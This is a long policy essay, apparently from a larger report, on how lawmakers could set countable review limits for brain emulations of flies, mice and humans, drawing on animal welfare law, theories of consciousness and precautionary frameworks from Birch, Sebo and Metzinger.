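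Completeness could help a drafter tell a whole brain from a part such as the cerebellum, or a whole fly brain from a fragment of one, but it is a poor guide across species. A limit at 90 percent of the source brain's neurons would stop an emulation of a worm with 300 neurons and allow one of half a human brain, with 43 billion. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a patient's brain to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient remains conscious.

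Measuring the level of detail is more complicated. Schons scores models on seven dimensions, including their wiring, the realism of each neuron, how connections change, timing and hormones. In a simple model, neurons might not fire in spikes. In what he calls a faithful emulation, each neuron has several separately modelled parts, connections grow and disappear, and the program keeps time to a millisecond or less. An inspector who can read code could check most of these features. But if the limit applied only to models with every feature, developers could avoid it by leaving out hormones. It would cover many ordinary laboratory models if one feature were enough, because many simple ones keep time to the millisecond.

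A limit on a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves, would combine size and detail, but it could restrict a fly model while allowing a mouse model. Schons says that a single detailed neuron can easily have 50,000 parameters. A fly model of 140,000 such neurons would have 7 billion, while a whole mouse brain with ten parameters per neuron would have 700 million. A limit of one billion would therefore stop only the fly model. That might be right if detail matters more than size, but a parameter count can't establish that it does.

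An inspector would often have to examine how a body connection works, because a demonstration can appear to connect a brain model to a body when it doesn't. Mineault found this in most of the fly games he could inspect. A limit on body connections might stop those games but allow a brain model with no body, even if its developers stimulated its pain-sensing neurons directly. Schons reports that, as of October 2025, nobody had connected a rodent brain model to a simulated body, so the largest animal models would have passed under such a limit.

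A drafter can combine several of these quantities. Kaplow separates how detailed a law should be from whether lawmakers fix its content in advance, so a complicated limit can still be a rule. But each condition added with "and" gives developers another way to avoid the limit, and each one added with "or" stops more harmless projects.

### Counting simulated time

A time limit modeled on the fourteen-day rule would have a different effect on emulations than on embryos. The rule keeps an embryo from reaching a later stage, but an emulation of an adult mouse starts as an adult. If it can suffer at all, it may be able to do so in its first second, and a fourteen-day limit would only cap how long the suffering could last.

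Even as a cap, the limit has to count simulated days. If a law allowed fourteen days of running time by an ordinary clock, a developer could run ten copies of a brain at 100 times natural speed. Each copy would go through 1,400 simulated days, or almost four years, which is longer than most mice live. The ten copies together would total 14,000 simulated days, or about 38 years. The slow Fudan University model would get through less than three simulated hours in the same fortnight.

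Counting simulated days accounts for speed but not for copies. If every copy gets its own fourteen simulated days, a developer can run a thousand copies within the limit. If all copies share one allowance, the ten fast ones use it up in about twenty minutes. A shared allowance makes sense if the worry is total suffering, and individual allowances make sense if the worry is that a single mind might suffer for a long time. Developers could be required to record each copy's simulated time and the total. A copy made from a saved state should also inherit the time the original had already run. Otherwise a developer could save a brain on day thirteen and restart it with another fourteen days.

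An inspector can calculate simulated time by multiplying the number of steps a program has run by the time each step represents. If a step represents a tenth of a millisecond, fourteen days takes about 12 billion steps. But a developer could make every process in the model ten times faster and declare each step a tenth as long. The computer would do the same calculations, but the log would show a tenth of the simulated time. To prevent this, the law would have to tie simulated time to the source animal, for instance by requiring model neurons to recover from a signal as quickly as the animal's own do.

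### Enforcing a limit on software

Inspectors can enforce the fourteen-day rule partly because human embryos are hard to come by. A laboratory needs donated eggs or embryos, incubators, trained staff and a licence, and inspectors can visit it. Someone who wants to emulate a fly brain needs only a file and a computer, and Schons says a modern laptop can comfortably run a brain of that size. Inspectors could not visit every home, and a developer who keeps the only log of a run can edit it.

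Larger models are easier to detect. By Schons's figures, a model neuron and its synapses take up between 1 and 100 kilobytes, which comes to at most 14 gigabytes for a fly but between 70 gigabytes and 7 terabytes for a mouse. He expects a mouse brain to need a cluster of advanced processors. Chomanski suggests that investigators might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use, and points out that projects with many staff are hard to hide. Energy use and staff numbers could reveal a mouse or human emulation, at least for now, but not a fly emulation on a laptop. Detection that relies on home computers being too weak for larger models will also become less effective as computers improve. The Warnock committee's briefing paper found the same fault in limits based on how long scientists could keep an embryo alive.

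A regulator would probably have the most control when an institution maps a brain's wiring, before anyone runs a model. Schons cites an estimate that 20 electron microscopes running continuously would need five years to scan one mouse brain. Few institutions could do that, and a regulator could require them to get approval before publishing a mammal's wiring diagram. Acting after publication would be too late, since the fly games appeared within days. But researchers with no interest in emulation also use these maps, for example to study disease, so restricting publication would slow much harmless work.

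Chomanski discusses licensing the people who make emulations, monitoring them and punishing abuse, but he expects problems with all of these. Companies seeking licences would try to influence the body that grants them, and a complete ban could move the work to a black market. A countable limit would reduce what a friendly official could do for a company, because outsiders could see that a model was twice the permitted size, but the company could still lobby for a higher limit.

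Emulated animals can't report abuse or sue, so Chomanski proposes letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of any damages. This would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse, though he concedes that they would then profit when it occurred. With a countable limit, the person suing would have to prove only that a model had exceeded the limit, not that it had suffered.

### How animal law turned evidence into countable limits

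Lawmakers have already turned uncertain evidence about sentience into limits that officials can count. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 requires licences for experiments that may cause protected animals pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm. It protects living vertebrates other than humans, and now also cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. The Act protects unborn or unhatched mammals, birds and reptiles once two thirds of the gestation or incubation period has passed, and young fish and amphibians once they can feed independently. A chick takes about 21 days to hatch, so the Act protects it from about day 14.

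EU Directive 2010/63 uses the same two-thirds point for unborn mammals. Its preamble cites scientific evidence that they are at greater risk of pain, suffering and distress in the last third of their development. Lawmakers had to turn evidence of a growing risk into a date, and they could reasonably have chosen another one. The British Act originally protected unborn mammals from the halfway point, and Britain moved to two thirds when it aligned the Act with the directive. The directive leaves out unhatched birds and reptiles, which British law covers.

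For zebrafish, the European Commission turned the feeding test into a number of days. Under its instructions for reporting animal use, laboratories count larvae from five days after fertilisation if they keep them at about 28 degrees Celsius. The temperature matters because warmth speeds up the larvae's development, much as a faster computer speeds up an emulation. Laboratories often finish experiments before day five so that the law does not cover the larvae, although nobody has shown that a larva begins to suffer on that day.

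Another way to turn evidence into a countable limit is to list kinds of animal. The UK government commissioned a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch to assess cephalopods and decapods, the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021) drew on over 300 studies and judged the animals by eight criteria, including whether an animal has receptors for harmful stimuli, whether painkillers change its response to injury, and whether it weighs avoiding harm against other things it wants. The evidence was strong for octopuses and true crabs and much thinner for some other groups, often because few scientists had studied them. The team nevertheless recommended that animal welfare law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient.

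The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers decapods and cephalopods along with vertebrates. It set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy, and it doesn't restrict experiments. Still, the British government had experts weigh the evidence for whole groups of animals, and Parliament then listed those groups in the Act, so an official who applies it to a shrimp needs to know only that the shrimp is a decapod.

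Lawmakers can also leave animals off such a list for reasons unrelated to sentience. Chomanski points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the species researchers use most. If an emulation law copied that list, a mouse emulation would need no approval, although the mouse is the mammal developers are most likely to emulate first.

A list of species works in animal law because one crab's nervous system is much like another's, and researchers cannot easily turn a crab into something other than a decapod. Two emulations of the same fly can differ in almost everything except their wiring, and developers can change either one within hours. A similar review for emulations would have to list model features as well as species, and reviewers would first have to decide which features count as evidence of sentience.

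## Choosing a limit from a theory of consciousness

British lawmakers extended animal welfare law to crabs and shrimps after a review found evidence that these animals are sentient. A neuron limit would be hard to revise in the same way, because nobody thinks suffering starts at a particular number of neurons. A review gate meant to prevent suffering naturally belongs where the evidence of suffering begins, and it should move when that evidence changes.

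A limit with that kind of reason is also easier to defend to the people it stops. Suppose an official halts a billion-dollar mouse project because its model exceeds a neuron limit. When the team asks why one more neuron matters, the official can only answer that the limit had to go somewhere. Warnock could give that answer about her fourteen-day limit because it stopped almost nobody in 1984.

Evading a sentience threshold might even prevent suffering. If the gate covered only models with feedback between brain areas, some developers would remove the feedback to avoid review. This would make their models unable to suffer if suffering depends on feedback, but if it doesn't, models that can still suffer would escape review.

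A drafter who bases a statutory limit on a theory of consciousness has to name a feature, a way to measure it and the amount at which a model needs approval. Most of the theories concern experience in general, so the drafter also has to specify what makes a conscious system capable of suffering. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes four conditions that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger considers necessary for suffering. A system must be conscious, have a model of itself so that its states feel like its own, be capable of bad states, and be unable to recognise those states as mere representations.

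Metzinger argues that engineers could prevent artificial suffering by reliably leaving out any one of the four conditions. Emulation developers mostly lack that option, because a mouse emulation that couldn't feel pain would be a poor copy. But the conditions still matter for partial models, since an emulated visual cortex might be conscious of stripes without feeling anything bad.

### What an inspector would look for

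Much of the disagreement among theorists is about whether running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Computational functionalists think it is, so in their view an emulation could be conscious on any machine that runs it properly. Others think the physical machinery matters too. The table applies five kinds of theory to a faithful emulation of a mouse brain. The last column is an inference from what each theory requires, because the theorists write mostly about human brains.

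| Theory | What consciousness requires | What to measure in an emulation | Faithful mouse emulation on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Information wins a competition and reaches the whole brain | Whether a stimulus sets off sudden, lasting activity across many areas | Conscious, if mice have a workspace and computation is enough |
| Recurrent processing | Higher sensory areas send signals back to lower ones | Whether feedback changes activity in the lower areas | Conscious, if computation is enough |
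| Higher-order | The brain represents its own states | Whether some activity tracks the state of the model's own perception | Unclear, because it is unclear whether mice do this |
| Integrated information | Physical parts constrain one another as a whole | The causal structure of the computer's circuits | Not conscious |
| Living-body views | The system regulates a body that has to stay alive | Whether the system maintains itself | Not conscious, or conscious only with the right kind of body |

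Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, compares the mind to a theatre. Specialised parts of the brain handle sight, memory or movement unconsciously and all at once. They compete to put information on a small stage, and whatever gets there becomes available to all of them. In neuroscientists' version, this happens through "ignition", in which a strong enough signal makes local brain activity suddenly spread and sustain itself.

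To test for ignition, an inspector could show the emulated mouse a series of flashes, each slightly brighter than the last, and record activity in every brain area. A sudden jump in widespread activity would suggest a workspace, and a gradual rise would count against one. But the drafter would have to say how many areas the activity must reach and how long it must last. Researchers developed the theory by studying humans, and nobody knows which details of the human case are essential. The philosopher Henry Shevlin calls this the specificity problem. A loose definition of a workspace might include a fly, while a strict one might exclude a living mouse.

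Recurrent processing theory is easier to check. When light hits the eye, signals first sweep from lower visual areas to higher ones. The theory's supporters think this sweep is unconscious, and that experience begins when the higher areas send signals back and the two levels start to influence each other. An inspector could find the feedback connections in the model's files before anyone ran it, then confirm in a short run that cutting them changes activity in the lower areas. But feedback is found throughout the brain, including in circuits with no known link to consciousness, and fly brains have many feedback loops too. A gate for any model with feedback would stop most of the hobby projects, and supporters of the theory haven't agreed on what kind or amount of feedback would justify a narrower gate.

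According to higher-order theories, a mouse that sees a cat has a conscious experience only if its brain also represents that it is seeing a cat. An inspector could look for activity that tracks how reliable the emulation's perception is, separately from what it perceives, and then check whether the emulation acts on this information, for instance by giving up sooner on a delayed reward after an uncertain choice. Rats do something like this in experiments. But a rat could do it by tracking how blurry the picture was, without representing itself as seeing anything, so not every higher-order theorist would accept the result as evidence of consciousness.

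A drafter who settled all these details would still have to choose between two readings of workspace and recurrent theories, which Chandaria and colleagues distinguish. The computational reading requires the program to pass information around in the right pattern, while the physical reading requires the parts of the machine to actually act on one another. Neurons in higher and lower visual areas act on one another simultaneously, whereas an ordinary processor fetches a few numbers, updates them and stores them again.

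Experiments on brains don't favour either reading of recurrent processing theory, because the neuroscience is the same on both. A law that adopted the theory by name would therefore be ambiguous about any emulation run on an ordinary computer, and nearly all planned emulations would run on one.

### Why integrated information theory depends on the hardware

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) accept only a physical reading, and their argument starts from experience itself. When someone sees a winking face, for example, the eye and the mouth belong to a single experience with a definite arrangement. IIT's supporters conclude that anything conscious must be a whole in the same sense, with parts that physically constrain one another.

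A system's present state limits what its previous state could have been and what its next state can be. Phi (Φ) measures how much the system does this as a whole. It is the amount of constraint lost when you split the system where the split does the least damage. A heap of sand scores about zero, because splitting it changes almost nothing. A network whose signals travel only forwards scores exactly zero, according to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022).

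Chandaria and colleagues reproduce two examples with six on-off units each. A mostly one-way network has a phi of 0.48, while a lattice with many loops has a phi of 11,452, measured in what the theory's supporters call intrinsic bits. Phi therefore depends much more on how the parts connect than on how many there are.

A simulation can copy a network's behaviour without copying its connections. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) designed a simple 117-unit computer to simulate a four-unit network with a phi of 391.25. The computer gave the same outputs as the network, but its phi was below 6. They argue that this result doesn't depend on what the computer simulates, and that a computer could possibly simulate every neuron in a human brain without having the person's experiences.

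Giulio Tononi, who created the theory, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had already extended this to simulated synapses in *Consciousness* (2014). They compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. The computer itself is real, so it has some phi. But each element in a digital circuit connects to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would divide into many tiny systems with low phi. They don't rule out consciousness in silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that an artificial brain with the right physical structure would be conscious, but an ordinary computer would not be, whatever software it ran.

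Functionalists reply that the comparison with a star assumes what it should prove. They ask whether consciousness is more like addition, which a simulated calculator really performs, or like wetness, which a simulated storm lacks. Kanai and Ma (2026) develop a careful version of this reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They agree that the machine's states must be real distinctions that affect what it does next, not just numbers that an observer interprets as voltages. The states must also respond to interference as the brain's states would. If a simulation meets those conditions, anyone who denies that it is conscious has to identify the relevant structure that it lacks.

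Supporters of IIT can answer this, because they have said that the missing structure is the brain's pattern of physical causes and effects. Kanai and Ma therefore don't refute them, but they do rule out an argument that review committees will surely hear, that a model can't be conscious just because it is "only a simulation".

IIT would be an uncomfortable basis for law because its supporters accept that an unconscious system could do anything a conscious one does. If an emulated person begged the staff to stop an experiment, the theory would imply that nobody was suffering, and nothing the emulation said could count against that conclusion. The theory could still be true, but officials would have to trust it over the kind of evidence we use to judge whether other people are conscious.

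### The cost of calculating phi

A limit such as "no system with a phi above 100" would be hard for an inspector to check. Calculating phi requires finding the split of the system into two groups that does the least damage, and the number of possible splits grows extremely fast with the number of neurons. A system of *n* neurons has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 possible splits. Each neuron can go into either group, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements. Swapping the groups gives the same split, so we halve that number, then subtract one for the case where a group is empty.

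The four-unit network has 7 possible splits, and the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* have about 4 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion splits every second would need roughly 10⁵⁵ times the age of the universe to get through the worm's. For the fly model of 127,400 neurons, the number of splits has more than 38,000 digits. The full task would be even larger, because an inspector would also have to repeat the search for every subset of neurons to find out which subsets form a conscious whole.

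Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, calls phi "non computable". That is slightly too strong, since researchers do calculate it for tiny networks. Approximations also exist, but a developer facing a criminal charge could reasonably ask why the court should trust one. For an emulation, the inspector would have to analyse the chips instead of the emulated neurons, and a modern chip has billions of transistors.

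If Tononi and Koch are right about ordinary computers, the drafter could avoid nearly all of this work, because those machines would need no calculation. The law could exempt every emulation on a conventional processor and require approval for machines whose circuits physically copy a brain's connections. An inspector could check this from a hardware specification, so it would be one of the simplest limits to apply, even though the theory's measurement is the most impractical. But this limit would exempt almost every project now under way, and if functionalists are right, some of those emulations could suffer.

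### Views that tie consciousness to living bodies

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, also doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, but for a different reason. He thinks the brain constantly predicts the state of the body, including its heart rate, blood sugar and hormones, in order to keep it alive, and that feelings are how we experience those predictions. In his view, hunger and pain matter to an animal because it can die, and a program faces no comparable risk.

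The implications for a mouse emulation depend on how strictly we take this view. On a weaker version, consciousness requires a system to keep itself going, which a machine could in principle do. An inspector would ask whether the emulation regulates anything that its survival depends on. Eon's virtual fly eats simulated sugar, but its brain model has no hunger, so eating does nothing for it. A developer could add a simulated metabolism, and the drafter would have to decide whether a number labelled "blood sugar" counts. On the stronger version, which Seth also develops, consciousness requires living matter, so no emulation on a computer would need approval.

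A functionalist would say that the body matters only because of the signals it sends. The forum post *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* argues that an emulation needs to copy only the dynamics that produce mental states and can leave out bodily upkeep. Seth claims that those dynamics come from bodily upkeep. Evidence from animals can't settle the disagreement, because every animal we know has both the signals and the body.

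A related objection concerns how much detail an emulation needs to be conscious. Chomanski cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who raises the possibility that consciousness depends on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If it does, an emulation that models each neuron as a single unit would leave out that process, and a sentience threshold would have to be set at a level of detail finer than the cell. None of the fly and mouse models built so far would reach it.

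Despite his doubts, Seth writes that it is "unwise to dismiss the possibility altogether" (quoted in Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*).

### How far experiments have narrowed the choice

The Cogitate Consortium's 2025 *Nature* paper, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, compared two of these theories directly. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance on what each predicted. The team then showed 256 people clearly visible pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They measured brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients.

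IIT's supporters predicted that areas at the back of the brain would represent the picture and stay synchronised with one another for as long as it was visible. Workspace theorists expected the front of the brain to represent the picture too, with a burst of activity when it appeared and another when it vanished.

Both theories correctly predicted some of the results. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, as IIT predicted, and the team could read some of the content from an area at the front, as workspace theory predicted. But the team didn't find the lasting synchronisation that IIT's supporters expected, which counts against their claim that connections within the back of the brain specify the experience. The team also mostly failed to find the second burst that workspace theorists expected, and the front of the brain carried only some features of what people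 saw. After early results came out in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience. That seems too harsh, since the theory made risky predictions and some of them turned out to be wrong.

The study tells a drafter less than its size suggests. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) says that confidence in applying IIT to machines should depend on how well the theory does in humans, and by that standard confidence would currently be modest. But even complete success would have left the hardware question open, because the experiment concerned where and when activity occurs in human brains. A functionalist could accept all of IIT's predictions about that activity and still think that a program with the same pattern would be conscious.

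Because no theory of consciousness is generally accepted, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues draw on several. Their 2023 report, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, lists fourteen indicators, features that one or more theories treat as evidence of consciousness. Examples are feedback in the processing of inputs, a workspace with limited capacity, and a way of telling reliable perceptions from noise. The latest version of the method appeared in 2025 as *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*. Assessors examine how a system works, without relying on how it talks. The more indicators they find, the more confident they become that it is conscious.

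The indicator method suits emulations quite well. A chatbot learns from human writing, so it may describe feelings whether or not it has any. An emulated mouse's behaviour is better evidence because it comes from copied wiring, except where developers trained a separate controller to produce it, as Eon did for its fly's walking. A faithful emulation should also have whatever computational indicators the mouse has. But treating those indicators as evidence of consciousness relies on computational functionalism, which Butlin and colleagues adopt as a working assumption. They leave out IIT because it is incompatible with that assumption. An inspector can therefore use the method to compare two emulations, but not to determine whether either runs on a kind of machine that can't be conscious.

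The indicator method also doesn't specify how many indicators a model must have before it needs approval. A law could require approval for any model with at least eight of the fourteen, but the method provides no basis for choosing eight over six, and the indicators aren't equally important.

Turning the indicators into a probability doesn't remove this problem. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* reports that the research group Rethink Priorities built a model with over 200 indicators from thirteen theories. Chandaria and colleagues built another, which also includes theories that functionalists reject. In their illustrations, the probability that current language models are conscious ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how assessors read the evidence and how much weight they gave each kind of theory. If a law set its limit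 at a probability of 0.1, whoever chose those weights would in effect decide which systems needed approval.

Their example of a living fly is more relevant. The fly scored highly, mainly because of evidence about its body and its interaction with the world. An emulated fly would lose most of that evidence even if its wiring were copied perfectly.

### Treating an emulation like its original

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a way to proceed without choosing a theory of consciousness. Under its principle of analogy, people should treat an emulation as having the same mental properties as the original animal unless someone shows otherwise. A faithful mouse emulation would get the same protection as a laboratory mouse, so an experiment that requires a licence and pain relief for the real mouse would also require them for the emulation.

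This principle has advantages for anyone drafting a law. Legislators have already decided which animals to protect, so the law could refer to the existing list. The burden of proof falls on the developers, who know most about the model. The principle also avoids setting a threshold that a living mouse might not meet.

The principle works less well for existing models, because none is a faithful copy. The Fugaku mouse cortex isn't a copy of any particular mouse. Taken literally, the principle would give the Fudan University simulation the protection of a human research subject, even though its wiring is largely guessed. Its developers would need consent from a simulation that can't speak.

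The limit needs amending for models of only part of a brain. It would be silly to treat an emulated cerebellum as a person, because a cerebellum on its own isn't one. It makes more sense to compare a partial model with the same part of the animal's brain, kept alive and cut off from the rest. That gives a fairly clear answer for the cerebellum, since people born without one are conscious. The answer is much less clear for an isolated piece of cortex, because nobody knows whether living cortex in a dish would feel anything.

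Inaccurate models raise a more serious problem, because an error could make a model's experience worse rather than reduce it. Brains contain circuits that dampen pain, and a mouse model in which they are too weak might be in constant pain, unlike a healthy mouse. Chomanski raises the same worry, that engineering mistakes could cause unintended suffering. So developers who show that a model differs from the original haven't shown that it is safe or needs less protection.

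The words "unless someone shows otherwise" are therefore important, and Kanai and Ma's demand helps apply them. Developers who want an exemption should have to say which structure their model lacks and why suffering needs it. The makers of the Beat Saber fly could do that easily, because their program had memorised one song, but a mouse team would have to do more than report that 9 percent of its predictions failed.

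But suppose the mouse team cites Tononi and Koch and replies that its emulation runs on an ordinary computer. If officials accept that argument, it exempts every emulation. The law would have to specify whether the argument is valid grounds for exemption, so the drafter would have to choose between theories after all. Sandberg's principle still helps the drafter, because it keeps the emulation protected while the theories disagree.

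### Reading every state, and the problem of circularity

In one respect, emulations are much easier to test than animals. An ordinary brain scan averages over many thousands of neurons at each point, and the Cogitate team could place electrodes only where surgeons needed them for medical reasons. An inspector can read every neuron in an emulation at every step. The inspector can also save the model, cut one set of connections, and rerun the same second to see what changes. A biologist can't rerun the same second in a mouse, because the mouse has aged and been affected by the first attempt.

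This makes a limit based on a workspace or on feedback more practical than it would be in animal law, but applying it still takes a good deal of interpretation. A mouse model with 70 million neurons and ten thousand steps per second would produce 700 billion voltages for each second of simulated life, none of them marked as part of a broadcast. The inspector needs a definition of a broadcast and a program that applies it, and two experts could write different ones.

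Timing is also a problem, because an inspector can count feedback connections in a file but has to run the model to detect ignition. If the test is positive, the team has already created what the gate was meant to prevent. A drafter could limit the harm by allowing a test run of a few simulated seconds, with no painful stimuli, before the full review. By the theories' standards, though, that run might still include a few seconds of experience.

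Emulations are also valuable to scientists who study consciousness because no one yet knows which theory is right. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's remark that brain emulation depends on several assumptions, including functionalism, and that the field can be seen as an attempt to test them. If officials prohibit mouse emulations until scientists know which theory is right, they may block experiments that would help answer that question.

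How much this matters depends on what scientists still want to know. An emulation would be very useful for testing whether feedback or a workspace explains what a mouse can perceive, but researchers can also study living animals, human volunteers and models small enough to need no approval. A gate would slow that work but not stop it.

The gate may hold back research into whether software can be conscious much less than it seems to. A functionalist and a supporter of IIT would both expect a perfect human emulation to behave just like the person and to insist that it was conscious. They would disagree about whether it was right, and watching it for longer wouldn't settle the disagreement. Sandberg's programme could establish that copying neurons is enough to reproduce a mouse's behaviour, but it couldn't establish in the same way that the copy feels anything. A regulator who opened the gate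 to find out whether software can be conscious would therefore risk causing suffering in an experiment that can't answer the question.

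## Setting a precautionary limit while the theories disagree

A regulator who can't tell whether an emulation suffers can still decide how likely suffering has to be before a team needs permission. Aviation officials already reason this way when they ground an aircraft over a suspected crack in its wing without waiting for proof that the wing will break. A review gate based on this reasoning would cover any model with a realistic possibility of sentience, whichever theory of consciousness turns out to be right, but its drafter would have to define "realistic".

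### Birch's sentience candidates

Jonathan Birch, who led the 2021 review of crabs and octopuses, develops the idea at length in his book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, set out his principles before criticising them. Birch starts from a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, which he thinks every reasonable moral view accepts. He calls suffering gratuitous if the activity causing it is indefensible, or if people took fewer precautions than the risk warranted.

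He extends this duty to uncertain cases through what he calls a sentience candidate. Anyone whose decision might hurt a sentience candidate has to consider which precautions would be proportionate, and failing to do so is reckless or negligent. Informed citizens should decide democratically what is proportionate, and revisit that decision when significant new evidence appears.

A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to show what might harm the system and which precautions might help. An emulated mouse would easily meet the second condition, because we know a lot about what hurts mice. But if a botched emulation had pain circuits that misfired, we might not know what would make it feel better or worse, and the definition, taken literally, would exclude it. A drafter could avoid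 this by using only the first condition to decide which models need review, and the second to decide which precautions to require.

Birch's candidates include all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs, adult insects and human fetuses from the second trimester. Spiders, insect larvae and nematode worms are "investigation priorities", meaning that they are not candidates but deserve more study. AI systems are candidates if they have the computational features that theories such as global workspace theory link to sentience.

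The book treats copying an animal's nervous system into software as one way sentient AI might arrive. Birch's list suggests how he would classify such copies. He includes adult insects because they all have a central complex, which he thinks does a similar job to the vertebrate midbrain, and leaves out larvae because theirs isn't fully developed. A faithful emulation of an adult fly would include a working copy of the central complex. Since Birch accepts some AI systems as candidates on functionalist grounds, he could hardly reject the emulation for being software. An emulated worm would probably be only an investigation priority, like the worm itself.

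Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that many theorists tie consciousness to how neurons connect across the brain rather than to any one region. Birch calls the line between adult insects and larvae a judgement call on which another expert panel could easily disagree. He also dismisses as speculative the theories on which plants are conscious, and his critics ask why the midbrain theories he relies on aren't speculative too. So experts applying the "realistic possibility" test must still decide which theories to take seriously.

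Birch proposes panels of 150 to 450 citizens to decide which precautions are proportionate. They would ask whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary, and consistent with how we treat similar cases. His critics doubt that so many people could deliberate properly. If 300 members spoke for five minutes each, one round would take 25 hours. Someone would also have to choose which policies the panels consider, and if experts did that, the first step would no longer be democratic.

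A panel might still work if it considered a whole class of models at once, such as all insect emulations, and reconvened every few years. It couldn't examine hundreds of fly games individually, so it would have to give inspectors a general rule, much as the review of crabs and octopuses gave officials a list of animals.

### Sebo's threshold, tried on a fly

In *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the philosopher argues that a system deserves some moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it matters. He compares this to drunk driving, which is wrong even if the chance of killing someone is only one in 100 or one in 1,000. When Rodriguez asks where "negligible" begins, he concedes that we might not be able to say precisely.

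Sebo and Robert Long used the lower figure to test how sceptical someone would have to be about AI. They took conditions that twelve theories propose for consciousness, such as having a body or a global workspace. They estimated how likely each condition was to be necessary, and how likely it was that no AI system would meet it by 2030. They concluded that only implausibly confident assumptions would bring the chance of a sentient AI by that date below one in 1,000. Sebo calls the model a proof of concept and accepts that such estimates may not be precise or reliable.

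An assessor could apply a threshold like this to an emulated fly by multiplying three probabilities: that living flies are sentient, that software could be sentient if flies are, and that this model copies whatever sentience requires, if software can be sentient. The figures below are invented.

| Assessor | Flies are sentient | Software could be | This model copies what matters | Chance that the model is sentient |
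|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |
| Undecided | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0.9%, or about 1 in 111 |
| Sympathetic | 60% | 50% | 30% | 9%, or about 1 in 11 |

With a threshold of one in 1,000, the undecided and sympathetic assessors would send the fly to review. At one in 100, only the sympathetic assessor would, and at one in ten, none would. If the undecided assessor raised the last estimate from 10 to 12 percent, their result would be 1.08 percent and they would also send the fly to review at one in 100, even though nobody could show that 12 was a better estimate than 10.

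The answer also depends on how the assessor divides the question. A developer could split it into ten steps, give each a 50% chance, and multiply them to get 1 in 1,024, just under the lower threshold.

Warnock's choice of day 14 was arbitrary too, but two inspectors counting days would get the same answer. A probability threshold also puts an arbitrary number in the statute, and each assessor must then supply several more arbitrary numbers to apply it.

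Sebo's drunk-driving analogy helps explain the difference. Most American states make it illegal to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent, however likely or unlikely a particular driver is to kill someone. Lawmakers could choose a figure like that because researchers had counted crashes at different alcohol levels, but nobody can count how many emulations of each size have suffered.

Officials could instead try to derive the threshold by weighing a precaution's burden against the harm it would prevent. Suppose a precaution imposes a burden *B* and would prevent harm *H* if the model is sentient, and the chance of sentience is *p*. On average, the precaution is worth taking if *p* × *H* is greater than *B*, so the threshold is *B*/*H*. If *H* is 1,000 units, requiring a form that imposes a burden of 1 unit is worthwhile if the chance of sentience is above one in 1,000. Cancelling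 a project worth 200 units is worthwhile only if that chance is above one in five.

This supports Birch's emphasis on proportion, because it means a registration form and a ban should have different thresholds. But the thresholds still depend on a guess about the size of the harm. If the harm to a fly were 10 units instead of 1,000, both thresholds would rise a hundredfold. The form would then be worth requiring only above a one-in-ten chance, and the ban would never be worth imposing.

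If a developer runs 10,000 identical copies of the doubtful assessor's fly model in identical conditions, the expected number of sentient copies is five. But either all of them are sentient or none is, so the developer is taking a 1-in-2,000 chance of making 10,000 flies suffer. A threshold applied to one model at a time would give the same result for 10,000 copies as for one.

### Metzinger's moratorium

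A moratorium would spare officials from estimating odds for each model. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Thomas Metzinger called for a global ban until 2050 on research that directly aims at creating artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He was mainly worried that such research could cause an explosive increase in suffering. He wanted researchers to refine the ban as they learned more, possibly lifting it early or extending it beyond 2050.

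The ban's end date is clear, but its scope depends on whether a team knowingly risks creating consciousness. An official would still have to judge whether consciousness is a realistic possibility, and also what the team knew. Eon Systems publicly takes seriously the possibility that its emulated fly has experiences, so the ban would probably cover it. A company that ran the same model but dismissed the possibility could claim that it wasn't knowingly risking anything. To avoid rewarding that dismissal, the drafter would have to base the rule on what a reasonable developer ought to have known.

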